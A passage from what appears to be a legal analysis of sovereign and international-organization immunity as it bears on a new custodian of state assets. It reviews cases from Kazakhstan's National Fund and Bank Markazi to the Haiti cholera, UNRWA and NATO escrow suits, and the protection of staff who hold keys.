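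*AIG Capital Partners Inc & Anor. v Kazakhstan* (Aikens 2005) applied section 14(4) to a case unrelated to monetary policy. An American investor and its local partner were building a housing complex in Almaty when the authorities cancelled the project and seized the site, saying they needed the land for a national arboretum. Arbitrators awarded the investors $9.95 million, which Kazakhstan did not pay. The investors then found £3.1 million in cash and £91 million in securities at a commercial custodian in London. The assets belonged to Kazakhstan's National Fund, which saves and invests oil revenue. The National Bank of Kazakhstan manages the fund and held the account in its own name.

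The investors argued that section 14(4) should protect only assets that a central bank holds in its role as a central bank. The custodian had made some 120,500 trades for the fund in 18 months, which looked like ordinary investment. Aikens held that the section covers any asset in which a central bank has an interest, whatever its purpose and even if the state is the ultimate owner. He accepted that this restricted the investors' right of access to a court, but thought the restriction proportionate. The rule was easy to apply and spared foreign states a trial about how they used their reserves, and article 21 of the UN convention suggested that other governments thought the rule legitimate. He added that saving oil revenue was a sovereign purpose, so the assets would have been immune even on a narrower reading.

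The cash was also protected because the custodian owed it to the National Bank, with which it had a contract, and not to Kazakhstan, which owed the award. English law lets a creditor redirect a debt only if it is owed to the person who lost the case. This argument would not help where the creditor has a judgment against the central bank itself. English courts have also protected government money at commercial banks. vLex's *AIC Ltd v Nigeria* reports that a judge released accounts of Nigeria's government and central bank at HSBC and the Bank of England.

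The investors' lawyer warned that states could abuse such a broad rule by trading in a central bank's name and then refusing to pay. He has a point, since a government that wants to protect an investment portfolio from creditors in London only has to register it in its central bank's name. But a depositor can check this rule before depositing anything, which the American test does not quite allow.

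### One fund in three countries

Kazakhstan's National Fund later faced much larger claims. In 2013, the Moldovan investors Anatolie and Gabriel Stati and their companies won an arbitration award of about $500 million against Kazakhstan over their oil and gas investments there. In October 2017, they persuaded a Brussels court to attach whatever the Belgian arm of Bank of New York Mellon owed Kazakhstan. The bank had taken over the custody agreement from the 2005 case and held the assets at its London branch.

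The bank told the court that it could not "fully exclude" that Kazakhstan had claims on it, and froze about $22.6 billion, more than 40 times the value of the award. In May 2018, a Belgian judge cut the freeze to $530 million and left it to an English court to decide whether the bank owed Kazakhstan anything.

Teare (2020), in *National Bank of Kazakhstan the Republic of Kazakhstan v The Bank of*, found that only the National Bank could demand the cash from the custodian, although Kazakhstan owned the fund under its own law. He left the Belgian courts to decide what this meant for the attachment. A press release from the Stati side, *Belgian Appellate Court Upholds US$542 Million Freeze of Kazakhstan's National Fund Assets* (PR Newswire, 2021), reports that the Brussels Court of Appeal upheld the attachment in June 2021. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, the attachment ended only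 after the same court found in November that the Statis had obtained the award by fraud. On that account, the money was released because of the fraud finding rather than immunity.

Two days after the fraud ruling, the Swedish Supreme Court ruled against Kazakhstan. The Statis had tried to seize the same fund's shares in listed Swedish companies, worth more than $90 million according to *Swedish Supreme Court* (Mealey's, 2021). Kazakhstan and its central bank relied on articles 19 and 21 of the UN convention, according to Magnusson's *The Swedish Supreme Court certain property owned by central bank is not*. The court's summary, *A foreign state was not considered immune from enforcement in listed shares*, states that the purpose of holding the shares was decisive and that a general aim of preserving and increasing the state's wealth for future use did not qualify them for immunity. The court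 sent the case back to a lower court to settle other questions.

Sweden's ruling is hard to reconcile with the text of article 21, which protects central-bank property whatever its purpose, but it does prevent the abuse that the investors' lawyer described in London. A fund's assets may be immune in one country and open to creditors in another, so for a depositor, the choice of where to hold them matters as much as the choice of custodian.

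The Government of Kazakhstan (2024) announced that the parties had settled in July 2024. DKnews.kz's *The Stati Case Closed* reports that by December the Statis had dropped their claims on the fund and Kazakhstan had regained control of the assets in Sweden. Orda's *Stati Case* puts the value of those assets at about $80 million.

### Switzerland: a link to the country

A creditor can seize a foreign state's property in Switzerland only if the state acted commercially in the transaction behind the claim, that transaction has a sufficient link to Switzerland, and the state does not intend the property for sovereign tasks. The property's presence in Switzerland is not enough.

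The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2009) relied on the second condition in ruling for a foreign central bank, whose country it did not name. A company with an English judgment from 1993 had obtained two attachments in Geneva, for 138.8 million and 136.7 million francs. The central bank failed to show that the dispute arose from sovereign acts or that the money served public tasks, but the claim had no real connection with Switzerland. The creditor had demanded payment into a Zurich law firm's account, and the judges held that a contract that lets a creditor name any place of payment creates no special link to the place the creditor chooses.

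Swiss courts created the link requirement, and international law does not demand it. Giroud and Vallélian report that scholars have heavily criticized it as a denial of equal treatment and access to justice, though the court recently reaffirmed it. For now, it gives strong protection to depositors with disputes outside Switzerland, but a later court could drop it.

The third condition can protect state property that no central bank owns. Giroud's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court provides guidance on rules of State immunity applicable* describes an attempt in Geneva to collect an award against Kyrgyzstan over a hotel project. The creditor, probably a Turkish construction company, found money at the International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade association that was collecting fees for the use of Kyrgyz airspace on behalf of a Kyrgyz state company. A judge granted an attachment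 for 11 million francs, but the debt-collection office refused to carry it out.

In November 2011 the federal court upheld the refusal. It found it reasonable to treat supervising airspace as a sovereign task and the fees as reserved for that task. IATA's own status played no part in the decision. The evidence about the money's use came from the Kyrgyz government, in notes and letters from a ministry, an embassy and an official representative. Swiss courts protect money only if the state has clearly earmarked it, so a state that keeps such property with a private custodian should record its public purpose in advance and keep it separate from other assets.

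### When a legislature changes the rule

Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, owned about $1.75 billion in bonds through an account at Citibank in New York. The account belonged to Clearstream, a securities depository in Luxembourg, which held the bonds for its customers. American courts had blamed Iran for attacks and awarded damages to more than 1,000 victims and relatives of victims, who sought the bonds as payment. Many of them had lost family members in the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

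Bank Markazi pleaded the same immunity as Argentina's central bank. While the case was pending, President Barack Obama blocked Iranian government assets in the United States. In August 2012, Congress passed a law that let the victims take these bonds despite any immunity. The law identified the bonds by the lawsuit's docket number. The judge still had to check that Iran was the real owner and that nobody else had a protected interest.

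Bank Markazi argued that Congress had decided a lawsuit, which is a court's job. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* in April 2016. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress may change the law for a pending case even if the change settles the outcome, and that the political branches have long controlled the immunity of foreign states. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that Congress had picked the winner.

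Iran then took the United States to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. The court ruled in 2019 that the treaty did not cover claims based on state immunity. In March 2023 it held, by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction over the treatment of Bank Markazi. The treaty protected "companies", and the bank did not count as one because it had bought the bonds as part of its sovereign work as a central bank. The court also found that the United States had breached the treaty in its treatment of Iranian companies and owed compensation.

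Bank Markazi's sovereign role thus kept it outside the commercial treaty's protection, and Congress had removed the immunity that such a role usually brings. No international court has decided whether the 2012 law broke the customary rules on central-bank immunity, and the United States has not joined the UN convention on state immunity. A government whose relations with Washington are as bad as Iran's would be unwise to rely on the American immunity statute.

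### Creditors and governments

Unlike a creditor's attachment, a sanctions order comes from the government, usually without a lawsuit. Lawyers disagree about whether state immunity restricts such orders at all. In practice, immunity has not stopped them, as with Russia's reserves in Europe and Venezuela's gold in London. A freeze can also help creditors by keeping the property in place until the legislature acts, as happened with Iran's bonds.

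| Custodian | Who can claim the immunity | Who can waive it | Can a legislature remove it? | Does it stop a government freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | The owner | The owner; in the US, also the central bank's government | Yes, by changing its immunity law | No |
| Securities depository | The owner, which may first have to prove its interest through several intermediaries | As for a commercial bank | Yes; Congress did so for Iran's bonds | No; the US blocked Iran's bonds first |
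| Another state's central bank | The depositor | As for a commercial bank | Yes, by changing its immunity law | No; the custodian must obey its own government |
| BIS in Switzerland | The BIS; the depositor can also plead its own state immunity | The BIS for its own immunity, the depositor for the depositor's | Not without breaking Switzerland's treaties | The treaties forbid a Swiss seizure, but the BIS can suspend access itself |

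## Lawsuits against international organizations

Argentina's creditors went to the BIS in Basel to collect a debt that Argentina owed, but a custodian can also be sued over its own conduct. A depositor might accuse it of losing property, a contractor might demand unpaid fees, or neighbours might blame it for an accident.

Courts take three approaches to lawsuits against international organizations. Suppose a firm claims that an organization never paid it for air conditioning. A court that follows the text of the General Convention will dismiss the suit, because section 2 makes no exception for unpaid bills. A court that applies restrictive immunity will probably hear it, because buying air conditioning is a commercial act. Courts in several European countries first ask whether the firm has another way to pursue its claim, such as arbitration, and some have refused immunity to organizations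 that offered no adequate alternative.

### Cholera in Haiti

*Georges v. United Nations* (2016), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, is the leading American decision on the treaty text. It concerned a cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010. The epidemic killed an estimated 10,000 people and sickened close to a million, according to a brief in a later suit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*.

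Haitian and American cholera victims sued the UN in New York. They alleged that it had sent peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was endemic and infections had just surged, without testing them for it. The UN stationed these troops beside a tributary of the Artibonite, the main water source for tens of thousands of Haitians. The victims alleged that sewage from the base then contaminated the river.

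Section 29 of the General Convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract and other private-law disputes to which it is a party. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. About 5,000 cholera victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. In February 2013 it refused to consider them, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters. That answer is hard to accept, since a claim over sewage in a river is a familiar kind of private dispute.

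The UN did not appear in court. The US government argued that the UN was immune, and a district judge dismissed the case in January 2015.

On appeal, the victims argued that the UN had immunity only if it met its duty under section 29. The judges rejected this in August 2016. They reasoned that section 2 names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, which implies that there are no others. Making immunity conditional on section 29 would also require plain words such as "if" or "provided that", and none connect the two sections. The judges gave great weight to the US government's reading, which matched their own.

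The victims pointed out that the UN had told the International Court of Justice in 1998 that its immunity did not leave claimants without a remedy. The court thought this showed at most that the UN considered section 29 binding. The victims also cited foreign judgments, most of which concerned other treaties. One was a 1998 Paris ruling on an agreement between France and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The victims called the agreement's text "virtually identical" to the General Convention, but the court discounted the ruling because the agreement had only two parties. This distinction is weak, since the number of parties does not change what the words mean, but the court's reading of section 2 does not depend on it.

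The victims' other main argument was that the UN had lost the convention's benefits by seriously breaching it. The Second Circuit held that private people cannot complain of a treaty breach unless a state has objected or the treaty gives them rights of their own, and no state had objected. It did not decide whether the UN had breached section 29. The court also rejected a claim to a constitutional right of access to the federal courts, because accepting it would also abolish the immunity of judges, prosecutors and legislators.

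American courts therefore treat section 29 as a duty that the UN owes to states. Haiti could have pressed the UN to fulfil it, but a government that relies on UN troops and aid has good reason not to. The plaintiffs in *LaVenture* argued instead that the UN had expressly waived its immunity when it repeatedly accepted liability for damage by peacekeepers. The courts dismissed their suit too.

In August 2016, the UN acknowledged a role in Haiti's cholera outbreak. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized that December and proposed a $400 million programme for the country, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

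### Another way to bring a claim

Outside companies supplied two computer programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, to the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. When the work ended, they claimed that German law on hired labour had made them employees of the agency. German courts dismissed the claim because the agency had immunity. They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had lost their right of access to a court.

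The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Germany in 1999. One "material factor" in its decision was whether the men had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The men could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. The court did not require the alternative to be as good as a German labour court, or ask whether either claim would have succeeded.

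National courts have applied this test with varying strictness. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a decision to deny immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organization, in a dispute with a former employee. The organization had an appeals commission, but it held no public hearings and its members were appointed for short terms by the organization's own governing body.

The Dutch Supreme Court was more lenient in a 2017 ruling annotated by Barkhuysen and van Emmerik. Staff unions had sued the European Patent Organisation over limits on strikes and union communications. The unions could not use the internal complaints procedure, but individual employees could, and the court considered that sufficient.

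A host can also demand a remedy before any dispute arises. Article 28 of Switzerland's *Federal Act of 22 June 2007 on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007) requires the government, when it concludes a headquarters agreement, to ensure that the organization arranges to settle private-law disputes satisfactorily, including those involving staff who have official immunity. The article does not require judges to lift immunity if the arrangements prove inadequate.

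### Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The UN had declared the town a safe area, and Dutch peacekeepers were guarding it. In 2007, ten female relatives of the victims and the Mothers of Srebrenica, a foundation for the victims' relatives, sued the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague.

Dutch courts at all three levels held that the UN was immune, and the relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They had a good argument under *Waite and Kennedy*, because no other forum would hear their claim against the UN. But the court rejected their application in June 2013, saying that the lack of an alternative does not automatically make immunity a breach of human rights. The claim concerned a military operation under the Security Council's powers to maintain peace, and hearing it would have let individual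 states interfere with that work through their courts. The judges also refused to make an exception for genocide.

The relatives had limited success against the Netherlands. In July 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the losses suffered by relatives of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had made leave their compound, because the court estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs if they had stayed.

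A custodian should be cautious about relying on the Srebrenica ruling, because the court gave special weight to peacekeeping. A dispute about storage fees or a missing deposit would have no connection with peacekeeping or the Security Council.

### The power plant in Gujarat

Restrictive immunity came to apply to international organizations in the United States through a dispute over a coal-fired power plant near Mundra, in Gujarat, India. In 2008, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), a World Bank affiliate that lends to private companies, agreed to lend $450 million for the plant. The loan agreement required the operator to follow environmental standards. The IFC's compliance office later found that the IFC had supervised the project poorly.

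Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, and other local people sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They said the plant had polluted the air, ruined farmland and groundwater, and harmed fish by discharging hot water into the sea. Lower courts dismissed the case because they read "same immunity" in the 1945 Act as the near-absolute immunity that foreign governments had when it passed.

In February 2019 the US Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to one in *Jam v International Finance Corporation*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the word "same" ties organizations' immunity to that of governments, so it changes when theirs does. The 1976 exception for commercial activities therefore applies to organizations as well.

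The IFC had warned that this reading would expose development banks to constant litigation, because nearly all their lending might count as commercial. Roberts replied that the 1945 Act only sets a default, and that an organization's founding treaty can give it more immunity. He also doubted that all lending by development banks would qualify as commercial, and noted that a suit must have a sufficient connection with the United States. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought Congress had wanted to protect organizations' work from such suits, and that much of this work would look commercial if a government did it.

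The rest of the case depended on its connection with the United States. Under the 1976 law, courts must identify the conduct on which a suit is really based. Jam argued that his suit was based on the IFC's failure to supervise the loan from its headquarters in Washington. A district judge, and then an appeals court in July 2021, found that it was really based on the plant's operation in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022, so no court ever tried the pollution claims.

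The ruling had little effect on organizations whose treaties grant immunity from suit that American courts apply directly. The UN has this immunity under the General Convention, and the International Monetary Fund has it under its founding treaty. The IFC's founding treaty has no such clause. The Congressional Research Service counts several dozen organizations under the 1945 Act, and many of them have weaker protection than the UN because the United States has not joined the 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies.

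Cuban doctors later sued the Pan American Health Organization, accusing it of helping Cuba force them to work in Brazil. They said it had passed Brazil's payments to Cuba through an American bank account and kept a fee. In 2022 an appeals court in Washington allowed that part of the suit to proceed, because moving money for a fee is a commercial activity and this had happened in the United States. The organization also relied on the constitution of the World Health Organization, which provides for the immunities necessary for its work, but the judges held that this provision had no direct effect in American courts. A custodian that charged for storage in the United States could be sued on the same reasoning if its treaty were equally vague.

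### The suits against UNRWA

Dozens of Israelis sued UNRWA in New York, accusing it of channelling more than $1 billion in ways that aided Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 (Stempel, *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency aiding Hamas attack Israel*, 2025). They also sued seven current and former senior officials (AP, *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas’ deadly attack on Israel*, 2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UNRWA had knowingly let Hamas use its buildings for tunnels, weapons stores and command centres.

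In July 2024 the Biden administration asked the court to treat UNRWA as immune. The Trump administration reversed that position in a letter of 24 April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Statement of Interest* (2025). Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) calls the new position surprising, because the government had consistently supported the UN's immunity in American courts.

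The government's new position was that UNRWA is a specialized agency, not a subsidiary organ of the UN. The General Convention covers subsidiary organs, which are part of the UN. It does not cover specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, which are separate bodies with their own founding treaties.

Judge Analisa Torres disagreed and dismissed the case in early October 2025. The General Assembly created UNRWA in 1949 and has called it a subsidiary organ in its resolutions, as does a UN organization chart from March 2025. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* reports that she gave little weight to either administration's statement because she found the convention's text clear. She also found the individual defendants immune and rejected an exception to immunity for violations of the most basic rules of international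 law, such as the ban on torture.

The blog calls the result plainly correct but criticizes Torres for making the plaintiffs disprove immunity, and argues that immunity should be a defence the organization has to prove. The burden of proof could matter to a new custodian, which would not have decades of UN resolutions to show a judge.

The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, and no ruling is known as of October 2026. *Infiltrated by Terrorists*, an article by the pro-Israel media group HonestReporting, reports that former US attorneys general and intelligence chiefs filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. It adds that a ruling against UNRWA could expose the agency to subpoenas and demands for evidence. Euronews reported that another group of victims and relatives, including American citizens, sued in Washington in mid-2025, relying on the government's changed position.

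In the cholera case, the UN could stay away from court because the US government argued on its behalf. When UNRWA was sued in a US court, it had to defend itself against the US government's arguments. A custodian should therefore have its own lawyers and keep clear records of its legal status, even in a friendly host state.

### NATO's escrow account

An escrow account holds money until the parties agree to release it or meet set conditions. A dispute over one such account comes closer to custody than any of the cases above. It involved Supreme, a private company that supplied fuel for NATO's mission in Afghanistan. Gulati (2020), in *The SHAPE v Supreme Litigation*, explains that Supreme's contracts were with a NATO headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands, which was acting for SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium. The contracts chose Dutch law but provided no court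 or arbitrator for disputes.

A later agreement set up the escrow account in Belgium. The supplier could submit any remaining claims to a working group of representatives from the two headquarters. In 2015 it instead sued both headquarters in a Dutch court for unpaid bills. It also obtained a court order freezing the escrow account.

A Dutch district court lifted the freeze on the account on 12 June 2017, and an appeals court agreed 15 days later. A 1952 protocol forbids, with narrow exceptions, any measure against a NATO headquarters "directed to the seizure or attachment of its property or funds". The appeals judges held that SHAPE had not waived its immunity from execution by setting up the account, according to Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters*. *Supreme Site Services v. Shape (C.J.E.U.)* (2021) notes that the district court also barred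 the supplier from freezing the account again, and that Belgian courts allowed enforcement of the Dutch decisions.

The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU rules on civil and commercial cases applied to a dispute over such a freeze. The EU court answered in September 2020 that the rules can apply even when a party claims immunity. According to the legal blog GAVC Law, the court stressed that the supplies were an ordinary contractual matter. The ruling concerned which country's courts could hear the dispute, so it did not remove SHAPE's protection under the 1952 protocol.

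A Dutch district court let the claim for unpaid bills proceed because the working group consisted of people connected to the defendants and so was not a reasonable alternative under *Waite and Kennedy*. The court also noted that a similar contract with another supplier had provided for arbitration. In December 2019 an appeals court reversed the decision. It found that no treaty gave the two headquarters immunity from this suit, but that customary international law did, because they had bought the fuel for an operation that the Security Council had authorized. It held that this immunity did not depend on the supplier having another remedy, and that the supplier had two in any case, the working group and suits against individual states.

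Gulati questions both alternatives, arguing that suing several states would risk inconsistent judgments and leave the claim against NATO unresolved, and that the working group lacked independence. His objection to the working group is persuasive, since the defendants' own representatives would decide the claim. The supplier was accused of fraud, so its claim may have been weak, but he points out that nobody could know without a hearing. He also notes that lawyers dispute whether customary law gives international organizations any immunity.

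The treaty's clear wording easily protected the account, but the treaty had no similar clause on suits, which led to years of argument. The account existed partly to settle the supplier's claims, yet SHAPE's immunity kept the supplier from securing the money while it pursued them. A depositor could face the same problem, because an immunity that keeps other people's creditors away from a deposit can also stop the depositor from using the courts to recover it.

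### Remedies for victims and interference by states

In the Haiti litigation, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights Organizations in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2015) argued that impunity contradicts the whole structure of international law and that the UN has a duty to provide redress for its own wrongs. The principle of functional necessity supports part of this argument. An organization needs freedom from interference to do its work, but it seldom needs immunity from claims over an unpaid fuel bill or a poisoned river. Gulati makes a similar point about contracts, noting that some international financial institutions already accept suits from their business partners.

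Defenders of immunity worry about national courts judging international organizations. If American courts could hear suits against UNRWA, one member state's judges could demand its internal records and award damages that all its donors would have to fund. Other countries' courts could do the same and reach contradictory results. The US government's change of position in 2025 lends some support to this worry, because its view of UNRWA's legal status changed within a year even though neither the convention nor the agency's status had changed.

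This is a good reason to keep such disputes out of national courts, but it does not justify denying claimants any forum. An independent tribunal could have heard the cholera claims without putting the UN under any member's control. Cost is a more serious objection. In 2011 the victims sought at least $50,000 for each illness and $100,000 for each death. If everyone in the *LaVenture* estimate had received those sums, the total would have been about $51 billion, several times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. The UN could have limited the cost with a cap, like the one of $50,000 per person that the General Assembly set in 1998 for most injuries and deaths that peacekeeping operations cause. However, a cap does little for victims if there is no forum to hear their claims.

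### Terms for a new custodian

A new custodian needs a treaty that expressly grants immunity from suit as well as from execution. The treaty should name every branch and subsidiary it covers, so that no government can later argue, as the United States did about UNRWA, that one of them falls outside it. A judge may be unable to apply even a clearly worded treaty, so the host and any other state where the custodian keeps money or property should make the immunity enforceable in their own courts before the first deposit arrives.

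Depositors need a right to arbitration. The tribunal should be able to order the return of property, and the deadlines for appointing arbitrators should be short, since a depositor may need its property urgently. The custodian should agree in advance not to plead immunity against an award. If its founders copied section 2 of the General Convention, a depositor could not rely on that promise to enforce the award, because no waiver under that section extends to execution. The BIS's agreement with Switzerland is a better model because it lets a successful claimant collect from the bank's own assets but not from other customers' deposits.

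Contractors, employees and neighbours will have no deposit agreement, so the custodian also needs a body to hear their claims. Its members should serve fixed terms, and the custodian should not have sole power to appoint them. They should hold public hearings and give reasons for their decisions. The UN promised Haiti a claims commission but never set it up, so the founders should establish this body before the store opens. They should also buy insurance to pay its awards.

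European judges would have good reason to uphold the immunity of a custodian that had a process for resolving claims against it. American judges applying a text like the General Convention's would not consider whether the custodian had one. In the United States, the process would benefit people with sound claims by giving them somewhere to take those claims.

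## Officials, and pressure on staff who hold keys

A treaty can bar police from entering a custodian's vault and creditors from seizing its contents, but a few employees still know how to open it. A state that cannot lawfully enter the building may try to get at the contents by pressuring those employees through their homes, relatives or passports.

### Tiers of protection

Senior officials usually have diplomatic status, which protects them from arrest and from almost any prosecution, even for private acts. Section 19 of the General Convention grants it to the UN Secretary-General and the assistant secretaries-general, along with their spouses and minor children. Article 13 of BIS's headquarters agreement with Switzerland grants it to the bank's President and General Manager. It also covers senior officials whom the General Manager designates with the Swiss foreign ministry's consent, so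 the host helps decide who gets the strongest protection.

Other employees have only functional immunity, UN staff under section 18 of the General Convention and BIS staff under Article 14 of the BIS agreement. Neither provision expressly forbids arrest. The General Assembly decided in 1946 that section 18 would cover all UN staff except local recruits paid by the hour, so it protects a Kenyan driver on a monthly salary in Nairobi. Article 14 covers staff "whatever their nationality" and continues to protect them after they leave.

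Experts on mission, who include many human rights investigators, work for the UN but are not its employees. Section 22 gives them immunity from arrest and detention and makes their papers inviolable. An expert on a six-month assignment is therefore better protected from the police than an ordinary official with 20 years' service. The BIS agreement treats the bank's foreign experts as officials and does not mention Swiss experts.

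The organization can waive any of these immunities. Article 19 of the BIS agreement requires waiver under nearly the same test as section 20 of the General Convention. The President and General Manager decide on waivers for the bank's staff, and the board decides for those two. At the UN, the Security Council decides for the Secretary-General. Section 21 of the Convention requires the UN to help the host's authorities administer justice and prevent abuse.

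### Gaps in functional immunity

If police arrest a key-holder for tax evasion, functional immunity does not apply, because her tax return is not an official act. Once she is in custody, an interrogator can offer to drop the charge in return for a password, and nobody has to mention the password in court.

A government can also put pressure on an official through her relatives. Section 18 exempts the spouses and dependants of ordinary officials from immigration restrictions and helps them leave in a crisis, but it does not stop a government from arresting them or having them dismissed from their jobs. Even diplomatic status under section 19 doesn't cover parents or adult children.

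States also have claims on their own nationals. Section 18 exempts UN officials from national service, but the United States joined the convention with a reservation that denies this exemption to its citizens and permanent residents. Foreign staff at the BIS are exempt from Swiss service, but under Article 16 Swiss staff are exempt from military service only if they are on a restrictive list that the bank and the government draw up together. The bank can ask the authorities to excuse other Swiss staff or postpone their service. A Swiss key-holder not on the list could be called up and have to obey military orders.

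Nationality may weaken even diplomatic status. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a diplomat who is a national or permanent resident of the host state normally has immunity only for official acts. Article 13 of the BIS agreement grants the immunities that international law gives diplomats, so Switzerland could argue that a Swiss senior official is also immune only for official acts.

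A host can also make a foreign official leave. Zoller (1989), in *The National Security of the United States as the Host State*, notes that the US Act of 1945 lets the Secretary of State find a person's presence "not desirable" and end that person's protection after a reasonable time to depart. The UN's headquarters agreement restricts the host more, allowing removal for abuse of residence through activities outside official duties.

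### Who decides whether an act was official

In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania then refused to let him travel to Geneva, saying he was too ill to work. In letters that reached the UN, Mazilu said he had refused to give up the report and that the authorities were putting strong pressure on him and his family. Romania argued that the General Convention did not protect him in his own country.

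The International Court of Justice unanimously disagreed in December 1989. It advised that section 22 covers anyone to whom the UN entrusts a mission, whether or not the person travels, and that an expert can rely on it against his own state unless that state has made a valid reservation. The UN had asked only whether the section applied, so the court did not rule on whether Romania had broken it. Romania had also rejected the convention's procedure for making such opinions binding. Its communist government fell a week later, so it is not known whether that government would have complied.

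Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, investigated judicial independence for the UN. After he told a magazine in 1995 that businesses might be influencing Malaysian courts, companies and their lawyers sued him for defamation, demanding about $112 million in total. The Secretary-General determined that Cumaraswamy had been speaking in his official capacity. The certificate that Malaysia's foreign minister filed with the court left out this finding, and the judges let the first case continue.

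In April 1999 the International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. It said that the Secretary-General is primarily responsible for deciding whether an agent acted officially, and that national courts must give his finding the greatest weight and can set it aside only for "the most compelling reasons". It also said that Malaysia should have told its judges about the finding, and that they should have decided on immunity at the outset. This time the opinion was binding under section 30. In 2000 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur upheld Cumaraswamy's immunity, more than three years after the first suit began.

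The 1999 opinion lets the UN determine first whether a disputed act was official, and that determination is presumed correct. This helps when a prosecutor describes official work as a crime. It helps less when the charge concerns something private, because the organization would have to show that the charge was a pretext. A new custodian should also write the presumption into its own treaty, because the opinion interpreted the General Convention, which applies to the UN.

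### A judge arrested at home

Turkish police arrested Aydın Sefa Akay, a Turkish judge on a UN criminal tribunal, at his home in Istanbul in September 2016, two months after a failed coup. He had been working there on a former Rwandan minister's request for a review of his genocide conviction. The tribunal's statute gives judges diplomatic immunity while they are on its business, and the UN demanded Akay's release. The Turkish courts considered him immune only for official acts.

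In January 2017 the tribunal's president ordered Turkey to end the prosecution and free Akay within two weeks. Turkey did neither, and in June a Turkish court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison for belonging to a terrorist organization, though it released him while he appealed. His detention had held up the Rwandan case for months. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated his rights, because his diplomatic immunity covered him and his home, even in his own country.

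Akay was right about the law, but the ruling came more than seven years after his arrest. Another state could still make Turkey's argument under a less clear treaty. A custodian whose staff work from their own countries needs a treaty that expressly protects them from arrest there.

### Loyalty investigations at the UN

In the early 1950s the US government put pressure on the UN's American staff mainly through their employer. A federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned employees about communist ties. Several invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed them. He also let the FBI fingerprint staff inside UN headquarters. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of the UN's American employees and job applicants.

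Functional immunity did not help these employees, because they were questioned about their politics, not their official work. The UN's administrative tribunal found for 11 of the 21 dismissed employees who challenged their treatment. The United States opposed paying their compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the awards. By then Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had ended the FBI's access to the building. The loyalty programme lasted until a federal court struck it down in 1986.

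Lie was supposed to protect his staff's independence, yet he gave in to the host state. If one person can dismiss every key-holder and waive their immunity, a state may need to pressure only that person. A custodian could require its board to approve any dismissal or waiver.

### UN staff detained in Yemen

The Houthis, who have also seized UN offices in the parts of Yemen they control, were holding around 70 UN personnel in late November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026). The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody* adds five former employees to the count. The total had fallen from 73 in June after two releases in October and a death.

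Mohammad el-Shami, who worked for the UN human rights office, was the second UN employee known to have died in Houthi detention. He had gone more than two years without a visit or call from his family, who learned of his death about a month later. In November the UN condemned a video in which a detained employee made what it called a "visibly forced statement". Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'* (2026) quotes a UN spokesman admitting that appeals to the Security Council and influential governments had not brought the results the UN needed.

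Since 18 August 2026, the Houthis have sent at least eight people for prosecution on espionage-related charges punishable by death, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026). Infobae's *Los hutíes del Yemen envían a juicio a 8 empleados de ONU* (2026) reports that two are UN employees and one is a UN consultant. Prosecutors have accused the eight of using humanitarian and human rights work to "destroy society's values".

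Real spying would fall outside functional immunity because, as Zoller notes, it is obviously not part of an international official's duties. American courts have convicted UN employees of it. But a prosecution based on someone's aid work concerns official acts, whatever the charge is called, and under the 1999 opinion the UN's view of those acts would carry great weight. The UN has called the detentions arbitrary and demanded everyone's release, but it cannot visit the detainees to check on their health.

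UN employees convicted of spying in the United States rarely served their full sentences, because their governments negotiated their return. In 1979, for example, President Carter released two Soviet employees and the Soviet Union freed five dissidents. The Yemeni detainees have no foreign government to bargain for them. Critics quoted by The New Arab say the UN treats local staff differently from foreign staff. A custodian that gives keys to local employees should decide beforehand what it would do to free those employees if they were detained.

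### Sanctions on court officials

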